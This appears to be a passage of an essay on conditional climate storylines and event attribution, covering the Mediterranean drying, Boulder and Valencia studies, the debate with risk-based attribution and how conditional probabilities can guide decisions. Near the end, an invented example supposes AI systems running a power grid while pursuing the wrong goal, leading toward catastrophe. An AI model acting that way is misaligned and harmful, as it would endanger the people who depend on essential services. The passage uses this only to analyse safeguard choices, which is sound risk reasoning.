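C is the local change in a variable such as rainfall, and G is global warming. P, T and V measure how far a model's three drivers (polar warming, tropical warming and vortex change) are from the average of all the models. The number a is the local change per degree of global warming when all three drivers are average, and b, c and d measure how strongly the local change responds to each driver. The term e is the part of the local change that the drivers don't account for.

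Polar warming made little difference to winter rain in most of the Mediterranean. That left two drivers, each of which could be strong or weak, which gave four storylines. To make these extreme but plausible, Zappa and Shepherd set each driver 1.26 standard deviations from its average, which puts each storyline on the edge of a region that would hold 80 per cent of a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the models. They therefore used statistics to choose the storylines, even though they reject the idea that the spread of the models gives the probability of each outcome.

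A stronger vortex increases drying in Spain and Portugal, while strong tropical warming increases it in the eastern Mediterranean. With both, the region dries about twice as much as in the model average. Shepherd's 2019 paper gives the decrease in rainfall, in millimetres a day, for the two extreme storylines and for one in the middle. It measures global warming relative to the 1960–90 average.

| Storyline | Loss at 1.5°C | Loss at 2.0°C |
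|---|---|---|
| Weak tropical warming, weaker vortex | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Strong tropical warming, stronger vortex | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A loss of 0.20 millimetres a day adds up to about 36 millimetres over the six months. According to Shepherd, scientists could statistically detect a loss of 0.08 millimetres a day, and a loss of 0.19 millimetres a day, about the size of typical year-to-year variation, would probably require significant adaptation.

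Every row of the table shows more drying at 2.0°C than at 1.5°C, but a conventional summary of the same results could hide this. It would give a loss of 0.09 (range 0.04 to 0.15) at 1.5°C and 0.12 (range 0.05 to 0.20) at 2.0°C, and a reader might conclude from the overlap that the extra half a degree makes no clear difference. The ranges overlap so much because they include uncertainty about the winds, which a comparison of two levels of warming can hold constant.

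The winds still matter more than an extra half degree of warming. At 1.5°C of warming, here measured from preindustrial times, Zappa and Shepherd found a gap of 0.09 millimetres a day between the extreme storylines. Going from 1.5 to 2.0°C added only 0.031 to the average loss. The contrast was bigger for strong winds in central Europe, where only the vortex had a significant effect. The two storylines differed there by 0.4 metres per second, while the extra half degree made a difference of 0.05. If the vortex weakens, these winds hardly change.

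Their equation explains only about 40 per cent of the differences between models in Mediterranean rain and central European wind, so the storylines may leave out much of what could happen. The links might also be coincidences among models that share code, although separate experiments and observations broadly support the links. Shepherd (2024) says in slides from a talk that, as far as anyone knows, any of the four Mediterranean storylines could be true. Evidence may eventually narrow the choice, since a review by Zappa found that drying caused by changes in circulation may already be emerging in the Mediterranean.

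These storylines have a second condition, the level of global warming. Scientists don't know exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but they can ask what a world two degrees warmer would be like without knowing this. The uncertainty affects estimates of how much carbon dioxide people can emit before warming reaches two degrees. In the terms used for AI storylines, it is upstream.

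### Which reasons need a well-understood part?

Shepherd and colleagues gave four reasons for using storylines: to divide up uncertainty, explore the limits of what is plausible, help people make decisions, and make them more aware of risk. Only some of these require understanding one part of the system much better than the rest.

The Storm Boris study was informative because scientists trust their models more on heat and moisture than on changes in the winds. If they knew equally little about both, they could still hold the winds fixed and rerun the storm, but they would have no reason to believe the result. Sillmann, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) make the same point more generally in *Event-based storylines to address climate risk*, writing that storylines are informative when the likelihood of a cause is uncertain but its effect is more certain. Their example is La Niña, a periodic cooling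 of the tropical Pacific that contributed to a severe drought in Texas in 2011. Nobody is sure whether global warming will make La Niña more common, but scientists have a better idea of what the resulting drought would do to Texas.

Exploring the limits of plausibility also requires enough solid knowledge to tell an unfamiliar outcome from an impossible one. Most climate models are too coarse to simulate the clouds that produce short summer downpours. Models with grids finer than four kilometres simulate them well, and they show much larger increases in downpour intensity as the climate warms. When a British water industry body wanted to know how intense storms might change, researchers combined these finer models with the Clausius-Clapeyron relation and records from places with comparable climates. All three agreed on the direction of change, and engineers used the results in guidance for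 designing storm drains.

When a storyline is used to make decisions, the well-understood part of the causal chain can be almost anywhere in it. After Storm Desmond flooded parts of Britain in December 2015, the government gave scientists six weeks to find out whether its maps of extreme floods were still adequate. As Sillmann and colleagues describe, the scientists searched thousands of simulated weather events and found a 1 per cent risk of regional rainfall 20 to 30 per cent above the record. Professional forecasters could not tell the simulated weather charts from real ones. The team then reran Desmond with that much extra rain and fed the results into local flood models. In Carlisle, the shape of the flood plain meant that 20 per cent more rain made the flood only slightly larger, and the water stayed inside the area on the government's map.

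The scientists used a probability to decide how much rain to add, but the answer for Carlisle depended on how water spreads over land surveyors had already mapped. They didn't need to know how warming would change the winds, or even how much moisture the air would hold. The method can also work outside climate science. Switzerland's civil protection office writes three storylines of increasing severity for each hazard it plans for, including technical and social hazards.

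Storylines can raise awareness of risk even when no part of the problem is well understood. Shepherd and colleagues argue that people respond more readily to events they have lived through, or can picture, than to statistics. The 2022 slide presentation *Storylines of past and plausible future climates for recent extreme weather events* reports that the peak of the July 2019 heatwave would have stayed below 40°C in a preindustrial climate and would come close to 50°C in a world 4°C warmer. Those temperatures are easier to imagine than a change in the frequency of heatwaves. Athanase and colleagues publish daily reruns of the world's weather online, with a three-day delay, so that people can look up a storm or heatwave while they still remember it.

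The main example in the 2018 paper gives this reason only mixed support. From 1995 onwards, studies simulated how particular imaginary hurricanes would flood New York. Officials apparently took cheap precautions in response to these storylines, but not expensive ones. In 2009 the city opened a subway station at South Ferry that cost about $550 million and had no substantial flood defences, although the first study had named the site as high-risk. Hurricane Sandy flooded the station three years later, and it didn't reopen until 2017. But the studies did help with emergency planning. Before the storm, transit workers removed electrical signal equipment from tunnels that were likely to flood, and most of the subway was running again within about a week. Shepherd and colleagues estimate that it could otherwise have taken a month.

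### Longer chains and the IPCC

Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues sort climate storylines into four varieties according to how far the causal chain runs. The shortest chains end with a region's climate, as in the Mediterranean study. Others continue to a particular hazard, such as the rain from Storm Boris, or to the damage a hazard does. One study examined how often the weather conditions behind a 2012 crop failure in the United States would occur in climates two and three degrees warmer. The longest chains include people's responses. Another study traced the damage from hurricanes through to the finances of the European Union's Solidarity Fund, whose health depended on how much money it was initially given.

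Researchers usually plan these chains backwards, starting with a harm that matters to someone and working back to the climate conditions that could produce it. Physics supports the early links in the chain, while the later ones depend on models of crops or economies, or on what local officials say about their own water supply. A storyline about a disaster fund, for example, includes human choices that physical laws don't determine. Climate scientists have accepted these later links as part of the method, but their confidence in the physics doesn't extend to them.

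The IPCC listed physical climate storylines among the key new topics in the 2021 physical science volume of its Sixth Assessment Report. Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues found that the report used storylines for several purposes, including describing unlikely events with severe effects, placing past events in the context of a changing climate, and giving regional information to people planning adaptation. The chapter on regional climate has a box on storylines, and another chapter uses them to address the possibility that the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than most estimates suggest.

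The report's glossary, which Sörensson quotes in a presentation on regional climate risk, describes storylines as "plural, conditional possible futures or explanations of a current situation". It applies the word both to weather events and to the joint future of the climate and human society. A simulated rerun of one storm and a story about the world economy can therefore both be storylines, although the physics used for the storm is far better established than anything used for the economy.

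## What did critics in climate science object to, and were they right?

Most specialists in attribution, the study of how far climate change is to blame for extreme weather, disliked the storyline approach when Kevin Trenberth, Theodore Shepherd and others proposed it. Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of science, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, defended it. *Climate Change Attribution* (Lloyd and Oreskes, 2018) describes a hostile and sometimes personal reaction, in which some critics said the proposal weakened scientific standards. The critics already had their own method, and several of their objections concern things it measures that a storyline leaves out.

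### Risk-based attribution

Peter Stott at Britain's Met Office, Myles Allen at Oxford and their colleagues developed risk-based attribution from 2003 onwards. They start with a class of weather events, such as five-day rainfall above a certain total. Using climate models and weather records, they estimate the probability of such an event in today's climate (p1) and in a climate without human influence (p0). They can then report either of two measures:

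Probability ratio = p1 / p0

Fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0 / p1

Suppose warming turns a one-in-200-year flood into a one-in-120-year flood. The yearly probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.83 per cent, so the probability ratio is about 1.7 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.4. In the warmer climate, two in five such floods are in addition to those expected without warming. If warming makes an event rarer, the ratio is below one and the fraction is negative.

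Some scientists have suggested that courts could blame climate change for the damage when the fraction of attributable risk exceeds 0.5, meaning that warming has more than doubled the probability of the event. Courts have applied the same test to illnesses caused by asbestos. García-Portela and Maraun, in *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change*, point out that under this rule a court would not blame climate change even if warming had raised the probability by 99 per cent.

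### The Boulder flood

In September 2013, a slow-moving low-pressure system over the south-western United States drew moist tropical air north to Colorado, where the mountains forced it upwards. About 430 millimetres of rain fell around Boulder in eight days, compared with an average of less than 50 for the whole month. The floods killed at least nine people and caused billions of dollars of damage.

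In *Northeast Colorado Extreme Rains Interpreted in a Climate Change Context*, Hoerling, Wolter and colleagues (2015) concluded that climate change had probably made such rain less likely. They used a climate model to simulate more than 10,000 five-day September rainfall events around Boulder for each of two periods, 1871–1900 and 1983–2012. In the simulations, the air held more moisture in the recent period, but extreme rain was rarer. In *Rising atmospheric moisture from global warming not to blame for 2013 Colorado flood*, an article on a US government climate website, Klaus Wolter explains that heavy rain also needs something to lift the air. The remnants of tropical storms might be reaching Colorado less often, or warmer air higher up might be stopping the moist air from rising.

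The press release and the local newspaper both announced "Climate change not to blame for 2013 Colorado floods", which went further than the evidence. The result came from a single model, and Climate Central (2014) reported that no other model had yet confirmed it. The introduction to the collection of studies in which it appeared, reposted in Coyote Gulch's *Explaining Extreme Events of 2013 from a Climate Perspective* (2014), was more careful, noting that when scientists fail to identify a human influence, there may still be one that they cannot distinguish from natural variability.

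Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of climate extreme events*, asked how climate change had altered the storm's effects, given the weather pattern that produced it. They accepted that the pattern was rare and that climate change had no discernible part in it. But in August the sea off western Mexico had been more than 1°C warmer than normal, and on 12 and 13 September Denver recorded its three highest September readings of atmospheric moisture since 1956. Natural variation explained some of the warmth, since the same waters had been as warm in earlier El Niño years, but they thought such warm water and moist air would probably not have occurred without climate change. They also thought Hoerling's model was too coarse to reproduce the storm.

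They did not simulate the flood themselves, although they wrote that their method requires a simulation. Pall, Patricola and colleagues did so in *Diagnosing conditional anthropogenic contributions to heavy Colorado rainfall in September 2013* (2017). They ran a regional weather model 101 times with the large-scale weather of that week, and another 101 times after removing the estimated effect of human activity. Human influence had increased the week's rain by about 30 per cent. Given the weather pattern, it had also made a week that wet or wetter at least 1.3 times as likely. The warmer air could hold only about 9 per cent more moisture. Pall and colleagues think the rest of the increase came from stronger winds bringing in more moisture, and from the heat released as that moisture condensed, which made the air rise faster.

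Researchers could not tell whether the weather pattern itself had become more or less common. If it had become about a quarter rarer, that would have cancelled out the higher chance of heavy rain when the pattern occurred. Hoerling and Trenberth could therefore both have been right, because Hoerling was asking how often such rain falls and Trenberth was asking how much fell this time.

But they disagreed about where the moisture came from. Trenberth and colleagues had used satellite images to trace it to the Pacific, while Hoerling and colleagues pointed to the Gulf of Mexico. In *Multi-method attribution analysis of extreme precipitation in Boulder, Colorado*, Eden, Wolter and colleagues (2016) followed the air back from Boulder for up to ten days and found that the Gulf was the main source.

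Eden and colleagues also examined records from 116 weather stations, which suggested that five-day rainfall as extreme as that of 2013 had become 1.9 times as likely since 1915, with a range from 1.1 to 4.1. When they combined the records with climate model results, they could no longer detect a change. They concluded that an estimate based on heat and moisture alone would have overstated the change in risk.

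### Does holding the weather fixed overstate the human role?

The critics' main objection, made by Stott and colleagues in 2016, was that scientists who consider only heat and moisture will always find a human effect, and "could overstate the role of anthropogenic climate change" where natural variability matters more.

The critics cite the case behind the one-in-200 and one-in-120 figures above. In 2013, parts of south-eastern Germany received a month's rain in three days. The extra moisture from 0.9°C of regional warming should have raised the odds of such rain from one in 200 to one in 120. But when scientists simulated the overall change in risk, they found none, and concluded that changes in the winds had offset the extra moisture.

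Lloyd and Oreskes replied that storylines are for cases where scientists do not trust their models of the winds. *Severe Weather Event Attribution* (Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd, 2019) repeats the reply and adds that the critics' counterexamples come from models of this kind. Anyone who cites those counterexamples is assuming that the models are reliable, which is the point in dispute.

This is a fair objection to using the German example as proof. But the critics said only that storylines *could* overstate the human role, and that claim doesn't require a reliable model. If nobody knows how warming affected the winds, nobody can tell whether a figure based on moisture alone is too high or too low. García-Portela and Maraun cite other studies in which changes in the winds made the human effect larger, so a storyline would understate it.

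Whether the critics are right depends largely on how scientists word the condition. In one passage, Trenberth and colleagues propose to regard the weather pattern as "largely unaffected by climate change". This is a claim about the atmosphere, and the critics may be right that it is sometimes false. In another passage, they take the pattern as given and do not assess whether it has become more likely. This second wording overstates nothing unless a reader forgets the condition.

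Readers do forget conditions, though, especially when they want to know whom to blame for the damage. García-Portela and Maraun suggest that storyline researchers could borrow a threshold from the risk-based method. For example, they might blame climate change for a flood only if its effect on the river was at least twice as large as the river's natural fluctuations. A threshold would stop people from blaming climate change for every flood it made slightly worse, but it wouldn't correct an exaggerated estimate.

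### Nothing about changing risk

Stott and colleagues also objected that a storyline gives no information about how the risk of such events has changed. The defenders accept this but say they were asking a different question. Shepherd compares a storyline to an accident investigation, where investigators want to know what caused a particular crash rather than how often aeroplanes crash.

*Foundations of attribution in climate-change science* (Lloyd and Shepherd, 2023) illustrates the difference with Prussian cavalrymen killed by horse kicks. Over 20 years, the number of units that lost a man this way each year closely matched the pattern expected of rare, random events. An army interested in the total number of deaths could reasonably treat them as chance. But each death also involved a particular horse and man, and the man's commanding officer could probably have told the family what might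 have prevented it.

Lloyd and Shepherd admit that when scientists don't know how warming affects the weather pattern, answering the conditional question does not let them move straight from explaining a past event to estimating future risk. That is a serious gap for a council deciding whether to spend its money on flood defences or a new school. The critics were right about this omission, but it does not make a storyline wrong about the event it explains.

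### The same faults in the risk-based method

García-Portela and Maraun argue that the critics' own method has similar weaknesses. To estimate a probability, scientists must first define a class of events, and their definition often leaves out the winds. The European heatwave of 2003 was so severe because high pressure stayed over dry soil for weeks. In their 2004 study, Stott and colleagues represented the heatwave by the average temperature from June to August.

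Climate models consistently project hotter European summers. Their projections for these stationary areas of high pressure vary, but on average they show slightly fewer of them. Hot summers could therefore become more common while heatwaves like that of 2003 become rarer. Stott's calculation may be correct for hot summers, but applying it to the whole 2003 event could overstate the human role.

The choice of models can also mislead. Simulations take a lot of computing power, so many risk-based studies use only a few models, and some use just one. If models differ on whether a region's storms will bring more rain, a small selection may include only those that project an increase. This is only a possibility for now, since García-Portela and Maraun say they know of no study in which it has demonstrably led to an overstatement.

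García-Portela and Maraun's argument about the floods in Germany and Belgium in July 2021 is less convincing. A risk-based study found that climate change had made such rain between 1.2 and 9 times as likely. They think this increase came mainly from heavier rain within each storm, because storms of that type may be getting slightly rarer. But scientists who include both effects and find that one is larger have not ignored the other.

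Even if all these criticisms are correct, they don't make storylines more reliable, but they do show that the risk of overstatement doesn't justify preferring the risk-based method in every case.

### Just-so stories

Lloyd and Shepherd warn their own side that anyone who explains single events risks telling "just-so stories", explanations invented to fit a known outcome. For example, climate scientists generally expect storm tracks to move towards the poles as the world warms, and about two dozen theories compete to explain why. A theorist may think a theory has succeeded because it gives the right direction, but there are only two directions, so a random guess would be right half the time.

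The account of Pacific moisture at Boulder shows how easily this can happen. Eden and colleagues traced the air and found that the account had mostly emphasized the wrong sea. It had been plausible because the Pacific was unusually warm, the air was unusually moist, and satellite images showed a river of moisture running north from Mexico. The best protection is to test each link, as Eden and colleagues did, with evidence that played no part in suggesting it.

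Statistical methods can also produce false explanations. Lloyd and Shepherd describe a correlation, across climate models, between how far southern hemisphere storm tracks shift and how long their natural fluctuations last. Physical theory seemed to support it, but other researchers showed that it appeared only because nobody had allowed for the seasons. They proposed a different correlation for winter alone, but that also failed because it combined the Pacific with other regions where storms behave differently.

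### When the well-understood part is wrong

In June 2026 Insua-Costa, Lemus-Cánovas and colleagues reported in *Structural warming biases distort extreme rainfall intensification estimates in event attribution* that errors in how climate models distribute heat could change a storyline's result threefold. Storyline researchers trust this part of the models most.

One study examined the Valencia storm of October 2024, which killed more than 200 people. It first simulated the storm nine times in today's climate, using a detailed weather model and slightly different starting times. It then simulated the storm again with the effect of warming removed. The pattern of warming came from six widely used climate models in 54 of these runs, and from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, in another nine.

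| Median share of the storm's rain due to warming | Warming from climate models | Warming from observations |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the region | 6% | 34% |
| Heaviest rain at any one place | 13% | 30% |

The climate models closely match ERA5 on how much the world has warmed on average, but over much of the northern hemisphere they put too much of the warming high in the atmosphere and too little near the ground over land. Most of the air's moisture is near the ground, so the models underestimated how much moisture warming had added. They also underestimated how readily the air would rise, because warm air rises more easily when the air above it is cooler. Weather balloons launched from Palma de Mallorca, about 250 kilometres from Valencia, recorded the strongest warming at low levels, as in ERA5.

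The figure of about 30 per cent is also uncertain. ERA5 is less reliable for its early decades, when there were fewer observations. The simulated storm was also weaker than the real one, peaking at a little above 300 millimetres in a day, compared with more than 700. Three other studies estimated that warming had increased the rain by about 20 per cent. On the same measure, the observation-based result is about 50 per cent and the model-based result is less than 10, even though the other studies used the same family of climate models. Choices such as how finely to divide the map, or which area to average over, evidently also matter.

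At Valencia, the usual way of building a storyline probably understated the human role, whereas the critics had worried about overstatement. Insua-Costa and colleagues expect the method to overstate that role where the models put too much warming near the ground. Risk-based studies that rely on the same models would have the same problem. Scientists were right to trust the physical law that warmer air can hold more moisture, but that was not enough to make the estimate right because they applied the law to the wrong pattern of warming.

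### False alarms and misses

Some of the critics' objections were about whether it is worse to miss a real effect of climate change or to claim one that doesn't exist. In 2011 Allen wrote that missing a real effect did "no particular harm to climate scientists as a group", whereas a claim that later proved false would damage their reputation. Stott and colleagues warned that people might waste money preparing for events that never came. Lloyd and Oreskes replied that the people with most to lose are those whom extreme weather might harm, not scientists. If scientists miss a real effect, those people may be left without protection.

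Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. When the evidence is incomplete, a scientist can raise a false alarm by accepting a hypothesis or miss a real danger by rejecting it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't decide how much evidence is enough without considering the harm each mistake would do. Winsberg and colleagues give the example of a glacial lake behind a natural dam of rubble. If scientists wrongly accept that the dam will burst within 50 years, someone will replace it with a concrete one unnecessarily, and if they wrongly reject this, the lake will burst through.

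Users of the risk-based method often begin by assuming that climate change had no effect, and they require strong evidence to conclude otherwise. This reduces false alarms but makes them more likely to miss real effects. Lloyd and Shepherd cite a study of a long drought in north-east Brazil that did not find sufficient evidence that climate change had increased the risk. Observations and a large group of climate models generally pointed to an increase, but two versions of the Met Office's model pointed to a decrease, which was enough to prevent a positive finding. A reader could easily mistake that result for evidence that climate change had played no part. Lloyd and Oreskes think that storylines may err towards false alarms instead, and that scientists should choose a method case by case.

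A defender of the risk-based method could borrow the answer that another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, gave to Rudner in 1956. Jeffrey argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave other people to decide what to do.

Winsberg and colleagues reply that scientists often don't have a precise probability to report. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 50 and 75 per cent. If a client insists on one number, giving a low one favours people who hate carrying umbrellas, and giving a high one favours people who hate getting wet. She can avoid that choice by giving the whole range, but then she has to decide how wide to make it. "At least 60 per cent" is more informative than "at least 50 per cent", but she is less sure that it is true. Some clients would prefer the more informative forecast and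 others the safer one.

Forecasts can depend on the forecaster's values to different degrees. Winsberg and colleagues accept that a wide range leaves more of the decision to the client than a flat statement that it will rain. The forecaster could also offer several ranges and say how confident she is in each. But she still chooses what to forecast, and in attribution that choice can matter more than the width of any range.

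### What the dispute settled

Two studies of the 2010 heatwave in Russia seemed to disagree about the role of climate change. According to Trenberth and colleagues, later researchers partly reconciled them by recognising that one was mainly about the winds and the other about the record temperatures. The argument over the Boulder storm had a similar outcome. Climate change could have made the storm wetter whether or not such storms were becoming more common, and scientists needed different evidence for each question.

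Lloyd and Oreskes conclude that neither method is right or wrong in an absolute sense, because the harm from each kind of mistake depends on the situation. A storyline is more useful to a family who want to know why their home flooded, while a probability ratio is more useful to an insurer who wants to know how often such floods will happen. Scientists who choose one of these questions are also choosing whose need to meet first, even if they call their method objective.

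## What can a conditional claim tell us if its condition has no known probability?

Someone with a good AI storyline but no probability for its condition is in the same position as an insurer who doesn't know how often floods happen. But some decisions don't depend on that probability, and we can identify them with simple algebra.

Write H for a catastrophe and C for the condition. The sum that gave the traveller her overall chance of missing a train was an instance of the total-probability formula:

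P(H) = P(H | C) × P(C) + P(H | not C) × P(not C)

A storyline provides evidence about only one term in the formula, P(H | C). Suppose P(H | C) is 40 per cent. If P(C) and P(H | not C) are both unknown, the overall probability could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If we also know that P(H | not C) is 1 per cent, the overall probability must lie between 1 and 40 per cent. Even a storyline with good evidence therefore can't settle an argument about p(doom) by itself.

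### Can the conditional probability exist on its own?

Textbooks usually define a conditional probability as a ratio:

P(H | C) = P(H and C) / P(C)

On this definition, if P(C) has no value then neither does P(H | C), so a storyline writer who declines to give the first cannot justify giving the second. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) that the definition is wrong. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is one half, even if we know nothing about Joe and there is no fact about how likely he is to toss it.

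Hájek rejects the reply that a person who knows nothing about Joe should put the chance of a toss at one half. The same reasoning would give one half to Joe tossing the coin while whistling "Waltzing Matilda", and one half again to his tossing it while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". A person who has never formed an opinion about Joe also has no hidden probability to discover, which weakens the reply that we can know a ratio without knowing the two numbers in it. When two children balance on a seesaw, we can tell that they weigh the same without knowing their weights, but each child does have a weight. Hájek also suggests that free choices may have no objective probability, and many AI storylines begin with a choice that some company or government has yet to make.

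The coin example shows that a conditional probability can exist without an unconditional one, but we may still not know its value. We know it for the coin because we know the coin is fair. To support a conditional probability of 40 per cent for an AI catastrophe, we would need evidence for every step between the condition and the catastrophe.

Climate scientists sometimes have good evidence for a conditional claim but not for an unconditional one. Lloyd and Shepherd point to a map of drought trends in the IPCC's 2021 report that shows no verdict on human influence for most of the world's regions. In another chapter, the IPCC assessed the causes of rainfall changes in three of those regions. It had high confidence, for example, that temperature patterns in the tropical Pacific explained most of the change in winds that had dried south-western North America. It did not fully explain what had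 caused the Pacific patterns, so the finding doesn't establish how much climate change contributed to the drying.

### From a conditional ratio to an overall one

Attribution researchers have worked out how the two kinds of result fit together. Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2024), in *Reconciling Risk-Based and Storyline Attribution with Bayes Theorem*, start from the probability ratio, which compares a world with warming (p1) to one without it (p0). For an event E, given a weather pattern C, the ratio is:

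PR(E | C) = p1(E | C) / p0(E | C)

Each probability on the right equals the probability of E and C together divided by the probability of C. Substituting and rearranging gives:

PR(E | C) = PR(E, C) / PR(C)

PR(E, C) is the probability ratio for the event and the pattern occurring together, and PR(C) is the ratio for the pattern alone. If warming has not changed how often the pattern occurs, PR(C) is one, so the conditional ratio equals the joint ratio. In the Boulder case, a ratio of 1.3 for the rain given the pattern and about 0.77 for the pattern would give a joint ratio of about one.

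In the slides *Storyline Approach to Extreme Event Characterization*, Shepherd says that the ratio for the pattern may be "negligible or highly uncertain". A researcher can safely ignore a change she knows to be tiny, but if she ignores an uncertain one, she has answered only the conditional question.

### When conditioning strengthens or weakens a finding

Buschow and colleagues also built a toy model to show how the choice of condition affects the result. It has two quantities, which could be a summer's temperature and the number of days on which high pressure sat over the region. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and the correlation between them is ρ. Warming raises the average of the first by s and the average of the second by t. In simplified notation, their result is:

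log PR(E | C) = d × (s − ρt) / (1 − ρ²)

Here d is the observed temperature minus the temperature expected given the high pressure, averaged over the two climates. With no correlation, the formula reduces to d × s, the result without any condition.

Suppose first that warming has no effect on the high pressure, so t is zero. If the high pressure was at its average level, the logarithm is then 1 / (1 − ρ²) times its unconditional value, or about 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. The logarithm is larger because high pressure causes much of the variation between summers, and fixing it leaves less variation to obscure the effect of warming.

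If warming raises both averages equally, so that t equals s, the multiplier becomes 1 / (1 + ρ), or about 0.56. Fixing the condition removes the part of warming's effect on temperature that comes with the change in the condition. Buschow and colleagues give the example of judging a hot August when one already knows that July was hot. Warming affected both months, so taking July as given hides some of warming's effect on August.

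These figures multiply a logarithm, so the difference between them is larger than it looks. An unconditional ratio of 10 would become about 600 in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

The result also depends on the observed value of the condition. Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2026), in *On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution*, compared the summers of 2006 and 2007 in central Europe, which were both about 1.5°C warmer than the 1961–90 average. Judged on temperature alone, each was about 10 times as likely in today's climate as in one without human influence. After they took into account high pressure, spring rainfall and the temperature of the surrounding seas, the 2007 summer was about 100 times as likely in today's climate, while the 2006 summer was about equally likely in both.

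In 2006 there had been ten more days of high pressure than usual, enough to make a hot summer likely even without warming. In 2007 high pressure had been close to normal and could not explain the heat. A reader who saw only the conditional result for 2006 might wrongly conclude that climate change makes no difference to hot summers in Europe. Buschow (2025), in *Unconditional apples and conditional oranges*, describes cases in which conditional and unconditional statements about the intensity of events can't be compared at all.

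### Observing a condition and imposing it

The phrase "given that the first train is late" can refer to a delay someone deliberately causes or to delays as they ordinarily happen. If a guard holds the train on a clear day, a traveller will almost certainly miss her connection. If snow delays the train, it may delay the second one as well, and she may still catch it. To work out how often she will miss her connection over a winter, she needs the probability of missing it across delays as they actually happen, including the snowy ones. If she is deciding whether to ask the guard to wait for a friend, she needs the probability of missing it when the guard holds the train.

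Statisticians write P(H | C) when they observe the condition and P(H | do(C)) when someone imposes it. Buschow and colleagues observed the high pressure in records and simulations. A scientist who forces a climate model to follow the winds of a particular storm is imposing those winds. The two probabilities can differ if something else affects both the condition and the outcome, as snow affects both trains.

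The total-probability formula uses the observed conditional probability, which is how often disaster follows failures that arise on their own. Suppose researchers put an AI in charge of a realistic simulated power grid, make it pursue the wrong goal and record how often the failure becomes a disaster. In real life, the countries that hand over their grids most carelessly might also have the worst emergency services. Disaster would then be more likely after a real failure than after a simulated one, even if the simulation was accurate in every other way. The experiment would still be a good way to test whether one step causes the next.

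### Choosing between two safeguards

This example and its numbers are invented. The condition C is that AI systems running a national power grid are pursuing the wrong goal. If C is true, there is an 80 per cent chance that the power stays off for longer than hospitals and water pumps can run on their reserves. If the reserves run out, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe given C, written P(H | C), is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40.

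A government can afford only one of two equally expensive safeguards. Safeguard A keeps enough engineers in practice to restart the grid by hand, which reduces the first figure from 80 to 20 per cent and P(H | C) to 0.10. Safeguard B provides larger fuel reserves, which reduces the first figure to 50 per cent and P(H | C) to 0.25. Neither affects P(C) or the danger from anything else.

| If P(C) is | Catastrophe by this route, no safeguard | With A | With B |
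|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |

Safeguard A is better in every row. It reduces the overall probability of catastrophe by 0.30 × P(C), and B reduces it by 0.15 × P(C), so A's reduction is twice as large whenever P(C) is above zero. Two ministers who disagree a hundredfold about how likely the AI is to go wrong can still agree on which safeguard to buy if they have good evidence about engineers and fuel.

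### A threshold in place of an estimate

The ministers may still disagree about whether to buy either. Suppose A costs 0.003 of the loss at stake, which would be £3 billion if the government values avoiding the catastrophe at £1 trillion. On a simple comparison of cost and expected loss, A is worth buying if:

0.30 × P(C) > 0.003

This is true when P(C) is above 1 per cent. The ministers only need to decide whether P(C) is above or below 1 per cent over the same period as the costs, rather than estimate it. If one thinks it is 3 per cent and the other thinks it is 40, they don't need to resolve the disagreement, because both estimates are above 1 per cent.

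If the safeguards differ in cost, the choice between them also depends on whether P(C) is above a threshold. Suppose B costs a third as much as A. Then neither is worth buying if P(C) is below about 0.7 per cent, B is the better purchase between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent, and A is better above that.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used this method to assess three American defences against hijackers who want to crash an airliner into a target, as on 11 September 2001. They calculated how likely an attack would have to be for each defence to be worth its cost, and left officials to judge whether the real probability was higher. A second barrier to protect the cockpit while its door is open would be worth its cost if more than one attack would succeed every 200 years without it. Arming pilots would be worth it if the probability of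 an attack were above 2 per cent a year, or about one every 50 years. Air marshals, who cost $1.2 billion a year, would be worth it only if there were more than two such attacks every year. Officials can see from these thresholds that the barriers are better value than the marshals, even without a precise forecast.

A threshold is only as reliable as the conditional figures used to calculate it. If safeguard A reduced P(H | C) by 0.10 instead of 0.30, its threshold would be 3 per cent, not 1. When the effect of a safeguard is the more doubtful figure, an analyst can instead calculate how large that effect must be to justify the safeguard. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) used an insurance model's estimate of losses from terrorism to assess a proposed rule on travel documents at American land borders. They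 found that the rule would have to reduce those losses by 7 to 13 per cent to justify its cost, or by twice that if the expected losses were half as large. They caution that this shows what a rule needs to achieve, not what it will achieve.

The threshold probability for acting also falls as the possible loss grows, a principle that *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies to AI. The paper considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could then justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for people who accept those estimates, but sceptics reject them. People may find it easier to agree on whether the probability exceeds 1 per cent than on its exact value, but a threshold of one in a billion makes agreement no easier, because nobody can tell whether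 the true probability is above or below it.

### Safeguards for different conditions

Safeguard A ranked above safeguard B without an estimate of P(C) because both dealt with the same grid failure. Stewart and Mueller could likewise rank their three defences because all three were meant to stop the same kind of attack.

Governments often have to choose which dangers to guard against. Suppose the alternative to safeguard A is a safeguard for hospital computers, which would reduce the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by 0.10 if criminals obtained a powerful hacking AI (condition D). Safeguard A prevents more expected harm if 0.30 × P(C) is larger than 0.10 × P(D), so the hospital safeguard is better only if D is more than three times as likely as C.

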